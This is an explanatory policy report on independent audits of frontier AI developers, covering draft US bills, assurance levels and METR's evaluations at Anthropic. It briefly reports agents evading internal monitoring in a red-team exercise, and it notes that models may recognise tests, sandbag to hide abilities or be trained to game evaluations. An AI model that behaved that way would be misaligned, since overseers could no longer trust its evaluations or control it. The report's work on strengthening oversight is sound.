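Congress has considered both private auditors and government evaluators. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, a federal center would license IVOs and set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. The IVOs would see unredacted records and send their results to the center, which could refer violations for prosecution and suspend bad auditors. The draft would fix two weaknesses in the Illinois law by having a public body vet the auditors and receive their findings, but developers would still choose and hire their own IVOs.

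In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also required outside audits. MLex reported that the bill would have blocked state laws imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas such as frontier AI audits. A weak federal audit requirement could therefore have prevented states from requiring better audits.

By early December the proposals had changed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations and block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

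The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would not choose or pay these evaluators. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, they could follow a model's development over months. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand frontier models, and evaluators who work beside the same staff every day may come to see problems as the company does. Someone outside the evaluation team would still need to repeat some of its tests.

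The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would face both an outside check and the threat of lawsuits, whereas the first version of SB 813 would have replaced most of that threat with an outside check. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

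## What outside evaluators of AI can verify

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to report whether each large AI developer followed its own safety framework. How useful those reports are will depend on what developers let the auditors see and whether the field has agreed on standards for judging that evidence.

### Abilities, safeguards, security and decisions

| Subject of the audit | Access the auditor needs | Agreed standard? |
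|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Several versions of the model, including one without safeguards | No. Many tests exist, but developers set their own danger thresholds |
| Safeguards against misuse and misbehavior | The power to switch safeguards off, and ordinary accounts with no special treatment | No |
| The developer's security | Its networks and the systems that store its models | For ordinary security, yes. For threats specific to AI, no |
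| The developer's decisions | Release records, incident reports, computing records and staff interviews | Mostly the developer's own policies |

Measuring a model's abilities requires the least access. A tester sends tasks through an API, the connection that business customers use, and scores the answers. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access. If the model writes a working cyberattack, the tester knows it has that ability, but a failure is less informative because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or extra tools. Testers also need a version without safeguards to learn what a criminal could do after getting around them. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reaches its answers, such as its written reasoning. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

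Special access can make it harder for auditors to test safeguards. A real attacker may split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. An auditor with a special account can't test whether the developer would notice this, while an auditor who tries it with ordinary accounts may lose those accounts for breaking the terms of use.

Safeguards inside the company are easier to test. In October 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The same month, OpenAI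 reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

Professional auditors already check security, and some leading AI developers get SOC 2 reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, methods for checking AI-specific protections, such as those for model weights, are much less developed. A developer that protects its customers' accounts well may still protect its training servers poorly. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

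Decisions are the hardest subject to audit, because the auditor has to compare written policy with what people did. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, questions whether the field is ready for audits. Cotra argues that companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If so, there is little that a contract could require a developer to conform to. An auditor can still verify narrower claims, such as whether a developer ran a safety test as described or followed its own release rules, but confirming those claims does not establish that the model is safe.

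Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers the wrong part of a company. Developers run many models at once, and an internal one may have more capabilities and fewer safeguards than the public product. A developer can also change a model's risks without retraining it, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. A model that behaves safely in a chat window may act unsafely as part of an agent that works alone for hours. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the whole company.

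### Four levels of assurance

To show readers how much an audit could have missed, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
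| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Gray-box access, full safety documents, interviews and some monitoring | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access and the right to examine anything | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
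| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An audit's level describes how deep the audit is, not how safe the company is. After a deep audit, auditors can conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because auditors at the lower two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

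In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. One of their first examples was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its report, so METR could judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI. They want AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers, such as those that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if there was heavy investment, but they called both dates uncertain.

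They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost at least two and a half times as much as the most expensive CMMC assessment. An AAL-2 audit would cost at least as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a first missed audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to buy one that thorough.

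The proposed levels borrow from accounting, aviation and arms control, and their value for AI is untested. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may soften its findings to keep its access or win more work, even if the fee is fixed. They want progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026 but don't recommend a particular one. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the developer, and auditors to assume the worst if a company refuses access without good reason.

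Accounting rules often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need seven clients to stay under 15 percent, and eleven to stay under 10. There may not be enough developers for even a few auditors to have that many clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

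### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access than an ordinary API test provides. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, their abilities may grow faster than the company can test them or improve its safeguards.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or about half a person-year. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes test scores for internal models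 and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the internal models made that explanation untenable.

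Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding them protects its commercial interests, but it is also reasonable on safety grounds if rapid progress is itself dangerous. Mowshowitz regrets that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence behind them, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

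METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

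METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early warning threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing alone doesn't show that METR's findings prompted the announcement.

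In May, METR (2026) had already judged the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence supported that conclusion. If METR had reported only a pass, readers would not have learned that the report's evidence was inadequate.

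The autumn assessment resembles AAL-2 in length and access. Its scope was narrower because it focused on the speed of research rather than a general audit of Anthropic's security and safeguards. METR also relied on data that Anthropic supplied, and an evaluator in that position can more easily catch a misinterpretation of the data than notice that some of it is missing.

### Who pays, who chooses and who decides what to publish

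METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Brundage and colleagues say the field relies on both philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Refusing fees removes one reason for an evaluator to be lenient, but a company can still choose its evaluator and end the arrangement.

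Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the evaluator METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it chose all three evaluators itself.

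Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's published criticisms are evidence that its approval isn't automatic, but they don't show whether an evaluator with legal powers would have found more.

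Companies can also influence what evaluators publish. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review evidence about the risk of AI agents acting against the company's wishes. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The effect of a right to redact can therefore range from little harm to the removal of most of the key evidence, depending on the assessment.

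In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may tell evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

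The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. But evaluators rely on interviews to check a company's decisions, and employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less. A developer has good reason to control who receives its secrets. An audit contract could address both concerns by listing what staff may discuss with the evaluator and forbidding retaliation against those who keep to the list.

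An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Unlike CMMC assessor firms, AI evaluators don't have to pass a government test of their own networks. However, California's SB 813 will make security lapses a factor in decisions to suspend an auditor.

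### How AI compares with cybersecurity

Audit results go out of date faster in AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of mostly software tasks that models succeed at half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold between annual audits and a thousandfold over the three-year life of a CMMC certificate. A test that was hard for last year's models may therefore be too easy to measure this year's, although longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous and the pace may change.

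A model may also recognize a test and behave better than in real use, or deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability. Ordinary computer networks don't do this, although their owners may prepare them for an inspection. Cotra adds that developers' training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. Unannounced checks, which helped in Gujarat, are less useful if the model can tell from the task itself that it is being tested. Auditors can use realistic tasks, study the model's internal activity or review samples of its everyday work, but the last two require deeper access than most evaluators get.

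CMMC has more than 110 assessor firms for tens of thousands of contractors. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time evaluating their systems for safety. A government could therefore audit every leading developer instead of a sample. But an evaluator that upsets one developer may lose a large part of its work, and random assignment achieves less if only two or three evaluators are qualified.

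Severe AI failures are too rare to show whether a certificate works. In the earlier sample-size example, researchers needed about 2,300 organizations in each group to detect a fall in yearly risk from 2 to 1 percent. If five developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 36 percent chance of ten years passing without one. If audits halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to 61 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the audits had helped. Regulators could count smaller incidents instead, but audits might prevent those without preventing a catastrophe.

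AI is easier to audit in one important respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of the tested model and a second evaluator can repeat the same tests on it. By contrast, a company's network changes from day to day, and the engineers who back-checked Gujarat's factories usually arrived about ten days after the auditor. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers both repeatable tests and access important.

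Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 98 percent of harmful requests, when the true figure is 90 percent. A second evaluator who repeats 100 randomly chosen requests should expect the model to comply with about ten, rather than the two that the auditor's figure implies. The chance that it complies with two or fewer is about 1 in 500. Repeating even this small a sample could therefore expose a serious error cheaply.

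Repeating the tests works only if the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers have updated models during an evaluation, or substituted weaker ones without notice when their servers were overloaded. Auditors can compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check whether the model they tested is the one customers use. Even then, repeating a test doesn't show that the test was a good one, and evaluators can't check a company's decision to release a model by re-running it.

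Regulators could also use exact copies to test the auditors. A regulator could have a developer plant a known flaw in a copy, such as a disabled filter, and see which auditors find it. The regulator could then measure their accuracy without waiting for a disaster, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

### Terms for a purchasing clause or safe harbor

The table lists terms that a government could adopt and the evidence that each would help. No experiment has tested these terms on AI developers. The experimental evidence comes from Indian factories, and most of the observational evidence comes from accounting, hospitals and defense contracting.

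| Term | Reason to expect it to help | Backed by |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the evaluator and pays a flat fee from a pool | False readings fell from 29 to 5 percent in Gujarat, where back-checks were part of the same package | Experiment |
| A second evaluator repeats a random sample of the tests, and the first evaluator's pay depends on accuracy | Gujarat used both in the same package, though the bonus began later | Experiment |
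| The developer can't change evaluators once an audit has begun | Companies that dismissed accountants late in the year fitted the pattern of audit shopping | Observation |
| A public body inspects the evaluators' work | Accountants reported more weaknesses after critical inspections | Observation |
| The evaluator may disclose that redactions affected its conclusions | METR's use of this right warned readers how much evidence was missing | Observation |
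| Staff may discuss listed subjects with the evaluator without retaliation | Insiders started five of the seven defense cases in the earlier table | Observation |
| Legal protection depends on what the audit finds, not just on having one | Hospitals installed encryption to earn an exemption but had no fewer publicized breaches | Observation |
| The buyer or regulator receives the full report | It could judge the evidence that the public cannot see | Argument only |
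| The contract states the assurance level and the exact systems covered | A developer could otherwise present a narrow audit as general approval | Argument only |
| Approval lapses after a major change or a fixed number of months | Models and safeguards change quickly | Argument only |
| The regulator tests evaluators with planted flaws | Severe failures are too rare to reveal which evaluators are accurate | Argument only |

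Some of these terms need adapting to a small market. A government with only a few qualified evaluators to assign would have to rely more on the second evaluator's checks. It might also need to hire that evaluator from abroad or from a government institute, so that the same few people don't end up checking each other.

A time limit on approval would not be enough on its own, because at the recent rate of progress, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in six months. The contract should also require a new review when the developer replaces the model, gives it a powerful new tool or weakens a safeguard. Minor updates are too frequent for a full audit of each, but automated tests could identify the ones that need a closer look.

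Brundage and colleagues suggest that government purchasing rules specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation, with stricter demands in fields such as health and defense. An agency could start with AAL-1 for routine office work and require AAL-2 where a failure could do serious harm. If it had to waive the requirement because there was only one supplier, it could publish the reason and set an end date so that the waiver did not become permanent by default. These particular rules are supported only by argument, not by empirical evidence.

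A safe harbor needs stricter conditions than a purchasing clause because it limits what injured people can recover. Brundage and colleagues think the case for a liability shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that the developer could not plausibly have prevented even by following best practices. They warn that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A legislature could set two conditions, though both are supported only by argument. It could limit protection to the risks that the evaluator actually examined. It should also cancel protection for any developer that deceived its evaluator or withheld important evidence, because AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits rely on the developer's honesty.
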